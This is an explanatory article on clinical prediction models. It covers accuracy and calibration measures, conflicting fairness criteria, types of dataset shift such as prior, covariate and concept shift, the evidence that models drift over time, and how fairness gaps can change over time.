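# Training-data drift and inequitable outcomes in clinical AI

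## How clinical prediction models are built and judged

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event, such as death within 30 days. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, and clinicians use it on new patients. Patients, medicine and record-keeping change over time, so the model's accuracy can change too. The records also come from health systems that have not served everyone equally well, so a model built on these records may help some groups more than others.

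### From patient records to an alert

Hospitals use some of these models to find patients on ordinary wards who are about to get much worse. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for this purpose. The team built it from 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022.

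The team first needed a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. They chose death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care. This label is easy to compute because hospital records include the time of both events. But it only approximates "getting much worse", because a transfer depends on a doctor's decision and the team could not tell planned transfers from unexpected ones. This makes it a mild case of a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing of interest.

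They then cut each stay into eight-hour blocks. At the start of each block, the model received 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the oxygen the patient was getting, and it learned to predict whether the event would occur within the block. They used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Deterioration is rare, so the team discarded uneventful blocks until half of the training examples contained the event. They transformed the model's output and scaled it from 0 to 100.

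On the ward, the software recalculates the score whenever a new observation enters the record, and raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. Churpek and colleagues examined a moderate-risk threshold of 93 and a high-risk threshold of 97, and judged the scores by what happened over the next 24 hours.

An alert can help a patient only if someone responds to it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a one-year trial of a different ward model, which raised alerts in 2,906 of 35,627 admissions. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of those patients within a day. Of these, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the other patients with alerts. The clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not account for.

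### Measures of accuracy

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 on 1.77 million earlier admissions to 21 hospitals outside Illinois, its AUC was 0.834, meaning it ranked such a pair correctly about five times in six.

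Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a patient correctly given a 30% risk would then be given 15% and fall below a 20% threshold. In live use, eCARTv5's predictions matched observed outcomes at low scores, but at high scores more patients deteriorated than predicted.

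The remaining measures depend on the threshold. The table shows results for 1,000 invented patients, split into two equal groups, from a model that raises an alert at a predicted risk of 20%. Deterioration is more common in this example than on a real ward, to keep the numbers readable.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Deteriorated, alert (true positives) | 60 | 30 | 90 |
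| Deteriorated, no alert (false negatives) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Stayed stable, alert (false positives) | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Stayed stable, no alert (true negatives) | 360 | 405 | 765 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who got an alert, which is 90 of 150, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome who got an alert, which is 85 of 850, or 10%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that were right, which is 90 of 175, or about 51%. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 85.5%, but it is of very little use here because a model that never raised an alert would score 85%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, makes the same point about screening for rare conditions.

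When the outcome is rare, even a good model produces mostly false alarms. At a threshold of 93, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a PPV of 9.0%, or about ten false alarms for each true one. Raising the threshold to 97 reduced the false alarms to about six for each true one, but sensitivity fell to 38.6%.

Models also differ a good deal in how many alerts they raise to catch a similar number of deteriorations. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, with thresholds set so that sensitivity was roughly equal. eCARTv5 raised alerts in 73,761 stays and caught 13,989 of the 16,693 deteriorations. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available score of this kind, caught slightly fewer and raised alerts in 47,710 more stays. A score that a nurse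 can work out by hand had a higher AUC than the Epic index. The eCART results call for some caution because both eCART studies list AgileMD, the company that obtained the clearance for eCART, among their authors' affiliations.

### Three fairness criteria and their conflict

A fairness gap is the difference between two patient groups in a chosen performance measure. Choosing the measure is difficult. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) sets out the three most discussed criteria in a common notation.

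- **Equalized odds**: sensitivity and the false positive rate are both the same in each group.
- **Demographic parity** (also "statistical parity"): the same share of each group gets an alert.
- **Predictive parity**: PPV is the same in each group.

Each of these three fairness criteria addresses a reasonable concern. A patient who is about to deteriorate needs the model to detect it, and equal sensitivity means the model is no more likely to miss such patients in one group than in another. Nurses who answer alerts need them to be equally reliable for every group, which is predictive parity. Demographic parity ignores outcomes, which can be useful when the outcome labels are in doubt. If the records undercount illness in one group, the other two criteria are calculated from those flawed records.

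The model in the table satisfies equalized odds. Sensitivity is 60% in both groups (60 of 100 and 30 of 50), and the false positive rate is 10% in both (40 of 400 and 45 of 450). It fails the other two criteria because alerts are correct 60% of the time in group A and 40% of the time in group B, and the model raises alerts for 20% of group A and 15% of group B.

The cause is the base rate, the share of each group that has the outcome, which is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the base rate. Then

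PPV = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, PPV must differ between them unless the model raises no false alarms. To raise group B's PPV to 60% while still catching 30 patients, the hospital would have to cut false alarms in that group from 45 to 20. Group B's false positive rate would then drop to 4.4%, compared with 10% in group A, so the model would no longer satisfy equalized odds.

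Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. The share of a group that gets an alert is *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), so with equal *s* and *f*, the two groups' alert rates differ by the gap in base rates times (*s* − *f*). This difference is zero only if the base rates match or if *s* equals *f*, in which case the model is no better than chance. Even a perfect model fails demographic parity here, since it would raise 100 alerts in group A and 50 in group B.

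Garg and colleagues show that demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together at a single threshold only if the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. In the example, the hospital could meet both criteria by raising 50 alerts in each group, with 30 correct in each. It would then catch 60% of the deteriorating patients in group B but only 30% of those in group A, where deterioration is twice as common.

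The conflict became famous outside medicine. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict reoffending, had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both sides could be right, because when base rates differ, no imperfect score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) retells the dispute and traces the mathematics back to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s.

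Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of such comparisons and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. This is a strong reason not to treat passing a list of fairness criteria as proof that a model is fair. The theorem is weaker as a claim about injustice, because a failed comparison may reflect any difference between the groups' data, such as one group of patients being older.

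The conflict matters less in practice when the equality doesn't have to be exact. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that with a small margin of error, many models come close to equal error rates and equal PPV at once, even when base rates differ moderately. In the formula above, raising group B's base rate from 10% to 18% brings its PPV to 57%, against 60% in group A, a difference few clinicians would notice. The criteria usually conflict, and the size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates.

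### Fairness metrics in clinical use

Researchers have mostly responded to the choice of fairness criteria by proposing more of them. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), Matos, Van Calster and colleagues searched a decade of literature and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care. More than half (33) depend on a threshold, which researchers often pick without a clinical reason. Few come with confidence intervals, even though some patient groups are very small.

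In their review, Matos and colleagues rate two of the three criteria, demographic parity and predictive parity, "use with caution". They call the third, equalized odds, inadvisable despite its popularity, because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one measure. They would rather see the rates reported separately. They recommend comparing AUC between groups, provided that calibration is compared too. They also doubt that equality is the right target. A gap of 0.10 in AUC may mean something quite different for patients when the two groups score 0.90 and 0.80 than when they score 0.70 and 0.60. They would set a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than insist on parity in every case.

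Their main criticism is that only one of the 63 metrics measures clinical utility. That metric builds on net benefit, which is the number of correct alerts minus the number of false alerts, with false alerts weighted by the odds at the threshold. A threshold of 20% implies that clinicians will accept four false alerts for each correct one, so each false alert counts as a quarter of a correct alert. In the table, group A's net benefit is 60 − 40/4 = 50 patients, or 10 per 100. Group B's is 30 − 45/4 = 18.75, or 3.75 per 100. Some of that difference is unavoidable because fewer people in group B deteriorate. But a perfect model would score 20 per 100 for group A and 10 per 100 for group B, so this model gives group A half of the possible benefit and group B three-eighths, even though it satisfies equalized odds exactly. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence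 models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes net benefit in its guidance on judging medical models in general.

UTICalc, a tool in clinical use, is an example of how a fairness metric and patient benefit can diverge. It estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two and recommends a urine sample by catheter when the risk reaches 2%. In 2022 its developers removed race as an input and added the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions. Sensitivity became more equal between Black children and others, and many recommendations changed. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, while of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

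Anderson and colleagues then used treatment costs to assign a value to the likely results of each decision. The average value stayed near 0.95, and the gap between the groups narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, a change they could not distinguish from chance. With so few children, this result leaves open whether the revision made outcomes fairer, and equal sensitivity between the groups could not have shown that either.

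### Change over time and differences between groups

Everything so far describes a model at one moment. Two separate questions are whether its accuracy changes over time and whether its benefits and errors fall unequally. The AUC of eCARTv5, for example, was higher for admissions from 2020 to 2023 (0.849) than for those from 2009 to 2019 (0.824). With the years pooled, it ranged from 0.814 among American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 0.862 among Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and was nearly the same for Black (0.831) and white (0.833) patients.

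Performance drift, a change over time in a model's measured accuracy, can leave a fairness gap unchanged if accuracy falls by the same amount for everyone. A fairness gap can also widen while overall accuracy stays the same, which is easier to miss. For example, one group might account for a tenth of the patients who deteriorate. If sensitivity falls from 60% to 40% in that group and rises from 60% to just over 62% among everyone else, overall sensitivity stays at 60%, and a hospital that monitors only the overall figure will miss the change.

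The usual cause of performance drift is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) called this "distributional shift" and grouped it with two other problems in a single framework for clinical safety. One is the reinforcement of outmoded practice, as when doctors stop using a drug after a safety alert but the model has no past data on the alternative. The other is the self-fulfilling prediction, as when a model gives some cancer patients a poor prognosis, they receive palliative instead of curative treatment, and their deaths then confirm the prediction. Their examples of these two problems were hypothetical, but they cited a real case of distributional shift, a kidney-injury model whose false alarms increased as the condition became rarer.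 They also noted that systems which ration access to care could perpetuate inequality, but treated that issue as outside the scope of their article.

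## How data change after a model is trained

Dataset shift can occur when a disease becomes rarer, as in Challen and colleagues' kidney-injury example, or when a new treatment, laboratory test or way of coding diagnoses is introduced. A correction that works for one of these changes can make predictions worse after another. Statisticians classify these changes by which part of the data's probability distribution is different.

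### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Let *X* stand for a patient's recorded features, such as age, temperature and laboratory results, and *Y* for the outcome. The joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability of each combination of features and outcome. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*).

P(*X*) describes the mix of patients. P(*Y* | *X*) is the risk for a patient with given features, which is what a prediction model estimates. P(*Y*) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(*X* | *Y*) describes the features of patients with and without the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines the usual types of shift by which of these distributions changes.

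- **Covariate shift**: P(*X*) changes and P(*Y* | *X*) does not. A hospital takes a model trained on elderly patients and uses it on younger ones, whose risk still depends on their features in the same way.
- **Prior shift** (also "label shift" or "prevalence shift"): P(*Y*) changes and P(*X* | *Y*) does not. An outbreak makes a disease more common, but the people who have it look like earlier cases.
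- **Concept shift**: P(*Y* | *X*) changes. A new treatment lowers the risk of patients whose recorded features are the same as before.

These definitions overlap. If prevalence changes while P(*X* | *Y*) stays fixed, Bayes' theorem implies that P(*Y* | *X*) changes too. The term "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes in P(*Y* | *X*) that a change in prevalence cannot explain.

Covariate shift, a change in the mix of patients, does the least harm in theory. A model that gives the correct risk for every type of patient stays correct when the mix changes. Its AUC can still fall if the new patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular models on new patients, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting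 for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the new patients being more alike. In practice no model is correct for everyone, and errors are most likely for patients who were rare in the training data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of covariate shift in which an urban hospital acquires rural primary care practices and begins to admit different people.

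The growing use of statins, which lower cholesterol, caused a clear case of concept shift. A cardiovascular model in England became miscalibrated because patients with a given risk profile were now less likely to fall ill. Such shifts can happen quickly. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), a study of a Polish intensive care registry, cites earlier work on patients who needed long ventilation after heart surgery, in which models fitted to two adjacent periods differed. Testing a model at a single date cannot reveal such a change.

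*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different sources of data shift usually occur together. For instance, new eligibility criteria can change the mix of patients, the prevalence and the meaning of the features at once.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Only a pure prior shift has a simple, exact correction. Suppose a model is well calibrated when 10% of patients have a disease. Prevalence then falls to 5%, but sick patients and well patients each look the same as before. The model still gives one patient a 30% risk.

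The calculation uses odds, the probability that an event occurs divided by the probability that it does not. By Bayes' theorem, a patient's odds of disease equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how common the patient's features are in people with and without the disease. The shift does not change that ratio, so only the prevalence odds need to be replaced.

1. The old prediction has odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429.
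2. The old prevalence has odds of 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111, so the likelihood ratio is 0.429 / 0.111 = 3.86.
3. The new prevalence has odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526.
4. The patient's new odds are 0.0526 × 3.86 = 0.203.
5. The new risk is 0.203 / 1.203, or about 17%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients before the change, 100 were sick and 900 were well. If 30 of the sick and 70 of the well had this patient's features, the risk for a patient with those features was 30 in 100, or 30%. After the change, 50 patients are sick and 950 are well. At the same rates, 15 of the sick and about 74 of the well have these features, so the risk is now 15 in 89, or about 17%.

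The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, 0.0526 / 0.111 = 0.474. The order of the patients does not change, so neither does the AUC. Sensitivity and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold also stay the same, but calibration and PPV get worse. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, PPV falls from 40% to 24%. If the hospital wants alerts for patients whose true risk is at least 20%, it must either rescale the predictions or raise the model's threshold from 20% to about 35%. Until then, patients with predictions between 20% and about 35% will trigger alerts that the hospital did not intend.

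To make this correction, a hospital needs to know the new prevalence and be confident that the shift is a prior shift. Prevalence might instead have halved because the hospital began to admit younger patients, which is covariate shift. The 30% prediction would then still be right, and changing it to 17% would introduce an error.

### Changes in measurement and coding

The data a hospital records can change even when its patients do not. For example, older tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in a variety of conditions. A model trained on the older results will overestimate the likelihood of a heart attack when a newer test is positive. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, lists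 this and many similar cases.

A model can depend heavily on hospital routine. In one analysis, when a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more informative than the result for up to 86% of tests. If a hospital then makes such a test standard for all new patients, a model trained before the change may predict higher risks for them even though they are no sicker. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.78 on X-rays from patients it had not seen. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, pain and other patient variables, the AUC was 0.67. When they also matched on variables such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, barely better than chance. A model that relies on such variables could lose accuracy as soon as the hospital replaces its scanner.

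Data can also change when hospitals adopt new diagnosis codes. In 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10), which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. In insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately shifted by more than 20%.

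Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, measured how the new codes affected prediction. Using 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they trained a separate set of models for each year to predict death in hospital, then tested each model on every year. The models generally did best on years that used the same version of the codes, even though the team had first merged both versions into broad shared chapters. The death rate was stable, so prior shift was not the cause. To protect privacy, the database gives dates only within three-year ranges, and the team's method of estimating the year may have made the break between code versions look sharper than it was. The main conclusions held when the team repeated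 the analysis with the original ranges.

Changes in coding can also change which patients receive a label. When the US Medicare programme introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. The fall in mortality suggests that hospitals had begun to code milder cases, so patients with the label no longer resembled earlier ones. The odds correction for a prior shift would then give wrong answers, even though the data look like one.

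### Abrupt, gradual and seasonal change

Changes in software and coding tend to be abrupt. In *Rethinking clinical prediction*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) used an earlier version of the Boston database and found that the AUC of a model for predicting death fell by 0.3 on patients treated ten years later, which can be enough to take a good model close to chance. Later work by the same group linked a sudden drop to the hospital's replacement of its record software, which changed how staff recorded the same measurements.

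The COVID-19 pandemic caused the best-known abrupt data shift in clinical AI. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts.

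In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) then counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before that date, the model raised 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients (9%). Three weeks after it, there were 1,363 alerts a day among 6,634 patients (21%). Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

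Part of the rise from 9% to 21% occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer patients, who were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equalled 14.4% of the smaller patient total, but the actual figure was 20.5%. The remaining six percentage points or so came from 410 additional alerts a day, which the cancelled operations cannot account for.

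It is less clear how many of these alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, on top of a covariate shift towards feverish patients. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that correct alerts can also overwhelm a ward. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. So although the number of alerts is good evidence of a heavier burden on staff, it is weak evidence about the model's error rate.

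Gradual change is harder to notice because no single week looks unusual. Statin use spread gradually, and the ages of people catching COVID-19 shifted gradually during the pandemic. Clinicians' responses to a model's own predictions can also change the data gradually.

Seasonal changes reverse within the year. Influenza peaks in winter, so a flu model calibrated for the whole year will predict too little flu in January and too much in July. A model can also depend too heavily on the usual seasonal pattern, as Google Flu Trends did when estimating the amount of flu in the United States. It missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow that pattern, and its estimates of ordinary flu grew far too high.

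### Drift, new hospitals and overfitting

A model may do worse in use than in its developers' tests because of overfitting rather than drift. An overfitted model has learned accidental patterns in its training sample, so it does worse on new patients from the first day, even if they come from the same hospital and the same months as the sample. A model can also fail because it is used at a different hospital.

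Separating these causes takes several comparisons. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.86 on its training patients, 0.81 on other patients from the same hospital and period, 0.80 on patients at that hospital three years later, and 0.72 at another hospital in the original period. Overfitting accounts for a loss of 0.05, drift for 0.01 and the new hospital for 0.09. Someone who saw only the first and last figures could not tell how much of the 0.14 loss came from overfitting.

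A model can perform much worse at a new hospital. One that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it and 0.74 at a public hospital for poorer patients. A model can also be poorly calibrated at a new hospital even though it still ranks patients well. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid cancer model whose AUC stayed close to 0.90 at a second hospital. Only 61 events occurred there for every 100 that the model predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.304. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that high predictions are too high relative to low ones. Overfitting also produces low slopes, so it is unclear from this test alone how much of the problem came from the change of hospital.

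Models are often used on patients from both a later period and a different place than their training data. The Epic Sepsis Model, developed on data from 2013 to 2015, performed worse than expected at Michigan on patients from 2018 and 2019. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* cites this as a consequence of change over time, but Michigan's patients may have differed from the development patients in other ways.

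Standard testing can hide drift. Developers usually pool all the years of a study and randomly assign patients to training or testing, so a model is tested on patients from the same years as those it was trained on. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) instead chose successive past dates, trained models on the data available by each date and tested them on all later data. They used six data sources, including cancer registries, COVID-19 cases, liver transplant candidates and chest X-rays, and found that random splitting overestimated later performance in several of them. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had tested a model over time. One likely reason is that data providers often remove or scramble dates to protect privacy.

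Commercial language models may themselves change. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered a set of radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The questions were the same, so dataset shift was not the cause. The company may have updated the model, or some answers may have changed because such models generate text partly at random.

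### Kidney injury, heart surgery and intensive care

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017) provides the clearest long-run evidence on calibration. Davis and colleagues built seven regression and machine learning models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each on the following nine years. Discrimination held steady for all seven, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but calibration drifted. Every model predicted too much kidney injury, and the excess grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

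The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, and Davis and colleagues closely linked this drop to the growing overprediction. If the change had been a pure prior shift, the odds correction would multiply every patient's predicted odds by 0.79, lowering a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%. But the prior shift can't have been the only change, because the methods drifted by different amounts. Davis and colleagues associated those differences with changes in how the features related to the outcome. Patients had also become older and more likely to have a history of cancer or diabetes.

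EuroSCORE, a model published in 1999 to predict death in hospital after heart surgery, had a larger error with a different cause. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model was predicting 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no consistent decline.

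A fall in prevalence alone cannot explain these figures. If only the death rate had changed, and the patients who died and those who survived each had the same features as before, the average prediction would have fallen too, because the model predicts higher risks for patients who die. The average prediction rose instead. Patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack (covariate shift), while surgery and anaesthesia had become safer for patients with the same features (concept shift). Safer surgery may have made surgeons willing to operate on riskier patients.

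Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, 2022) divided intensive care patients in the Boston database into four periods, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. They trained neural networks to make four predictions four hours after admission: death within a week, a long stay, the start of invasive ventilation, and sepsis. Networks trained only on the earliest period did worst on sepsis. In 2017–2019 their AUC was 0.090 lower (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101) than that of networks trained on patients from 2017–2019. The difference was smaller for death and ventilation.

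Guo and colleagues restated the sepsis results for 100 typical admissions in which 11 patients develop sepsis, using a predicted risk of 10% as the threshold for action.

| Training data | Test data | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, robustness training | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
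| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

A clinician relying on the original test results would have expected 4 missed cases and 25 false alarms. The old networks would have produced one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. These figures are averages over a changing population, in which the share of patients recorded as white fell from 75% to 61%, and they do not show whether performance fell equally for every group.

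### Why training for robustness did not help

The study mainly tested whether a different kind of training could protect a model from later changes in the data. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training patients and ignores when they were treated. The robust methods also use the treatment period. Some look for relationships that hold equally well in every period. Others adjust the network's internal representation until patients from different periods look alike, and one gives extra weight to the period with the largest errors. Guo and colleagues also let some methods use data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes.

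The robust training methods gave no consistent gain over ordinary training on the same 2008–2016 patients, with some networks slightly better and others slightly worse. Newer data made more difference than the choice of method. Ordinary networks trained on 2008–2016 data had AUCs up to 0.049 higher than those trained on 2008–2010 data alone, but up to 0.071 lower than those trained on 2017–2019 data.

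This is partly because the robust methods ended up close to ordinary training. Each method has a setting for how strongly to enforce similarity between periods, and tuning tended to choose low values. Higher values did not improve the results.

Making periods look alike can also be the wrong goal. The share of patients who developed sepsis fell from 12.7% to 10.6%. If a network's internal representation separates patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't, it should look different in periods with different sepsis rates. Forcing the periods to match can blur that separation. Data from patients without recorded outcomes don't solve the problem, because they show how the features have changed but not whether the same features now carry a different risk. A relationship that held from 2008 to 2016 also may not hold in 2017.

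Guo and colleagues conclude that such methods struggle without explicit knowledge of the type of shift. The Boston hospital's experience supports this. When the hospital changed its record software, clinical experts knew what had changed and could repair it directly. They grouped the recorded items by what each measured, so that old and new entries for the same measurement counted as one, and this reduced the loss of accuracy. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, a later paper, reports better results from a different approach, in which networks are first trained on large numbers of unlabelled patient records and then adapted to a particular prediction.

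### Whether models inevitably decay

Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an "expiration date", which is usually unstated. The evidence that calibration worsens over time is strong. In *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) found 15 clinical studies that had tried to protect a model against change over time. All 11 studies that examined calibration reported that it got worse, while only 3 of the 12 that examined discrimination reported a decline. The odds correction helps explain the difference, since a change in the outcome rate, the cause these studies reported most often, worsens calibration but doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

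The review probably overstates how common drift is. It included only studies that applied a remedy, and researchers have little reason to develop a remedy for a model that is working well. The studies also had no agreed standard for how large a change counts as deterioration.

Much of the evidence for severe loss of discrimination comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which is the source of the MIMIC databases and changed its record software and diagnosis codes during the years studied. All three studies that found worse discrimination used its data, while the nine that found no clear decline used data from several centres. The 0.3 loss that Nestor and colleagues reported and the 0.090 loss in sepsis prediction were measured in its patients, and the study of the new diagnosis codes used them too. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) used the hospital's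 data to study replicas they had built of commercial sepsis models. Only some of the replicas degraded, but one, based on the features in Epic's model, fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade.

Models elsewhere have deteriorated less. Guan and colleagues describe a study by Young and Steele (2022) that used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland to track the performance of four in-hospital mortality models over two and a half years. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, and their performance declined gradually. Standard cross-validation before deployment did not predict how long a model would remain reliable.

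The most recent long comparison, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), is more favourable still. It used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train one model on each year from 2008 to 2017, and tested all ten on patients from 2018. For predicting death, the model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. The best model, at 0.881, used data from 2013, so newer data was not always better. However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, and a model can keep its ranking for a decade while its predicted risks become badly wrong, as EuroSCORE did.

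Two studies of risk models for UK heart surgery give mixed evidence of drift, even though they cover similar years. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, found strong evidence of drift in five machine learning models on a large UK dataset from 2012 to 2019. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, fitted a regression model to operations at one Manchester hospital from 2009 to 2011 and left it unchanged. They tested it yearly up to 2019 and found evidence of miscalibration in 2014. Their data included only about 43 deaths a year, so they could easily have missed smaller errors in the other years.

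Measurable drift may also make little practical difference. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. Their AUCs did not change significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models' net benefit did not decrease. A shift in predicted risk changes a decision only if it moves a patient across the threshold. If the kidney-injury rate falls from 7.7% to 6.2% and nothing else changes, a hospital with a 20% threshold wrongly includes patients with predictions between 20% and 24%. If the rate instead falls from 10% to 5%, the range widens to 20% to 35% and is likely to include many more patients.

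## How gaps between patient groups change over time

Fairness drift is a change over time in a fairness gap. If *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₀(*t*) are a model's results on some performance measure in two patient groups during period *t*, the gap is

*G*(*t*) = *M*₁(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*),

and fairness drift is any change in *G* from one period to another. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, gave an early definition in similar terms, "differential performance drift across subpopulations". A model that has always been 10 points less sensitive in one group has a fairness gap but no fairness drift. A model with no gap at launch can develop one later, and it can do so on one measure while another stays level.

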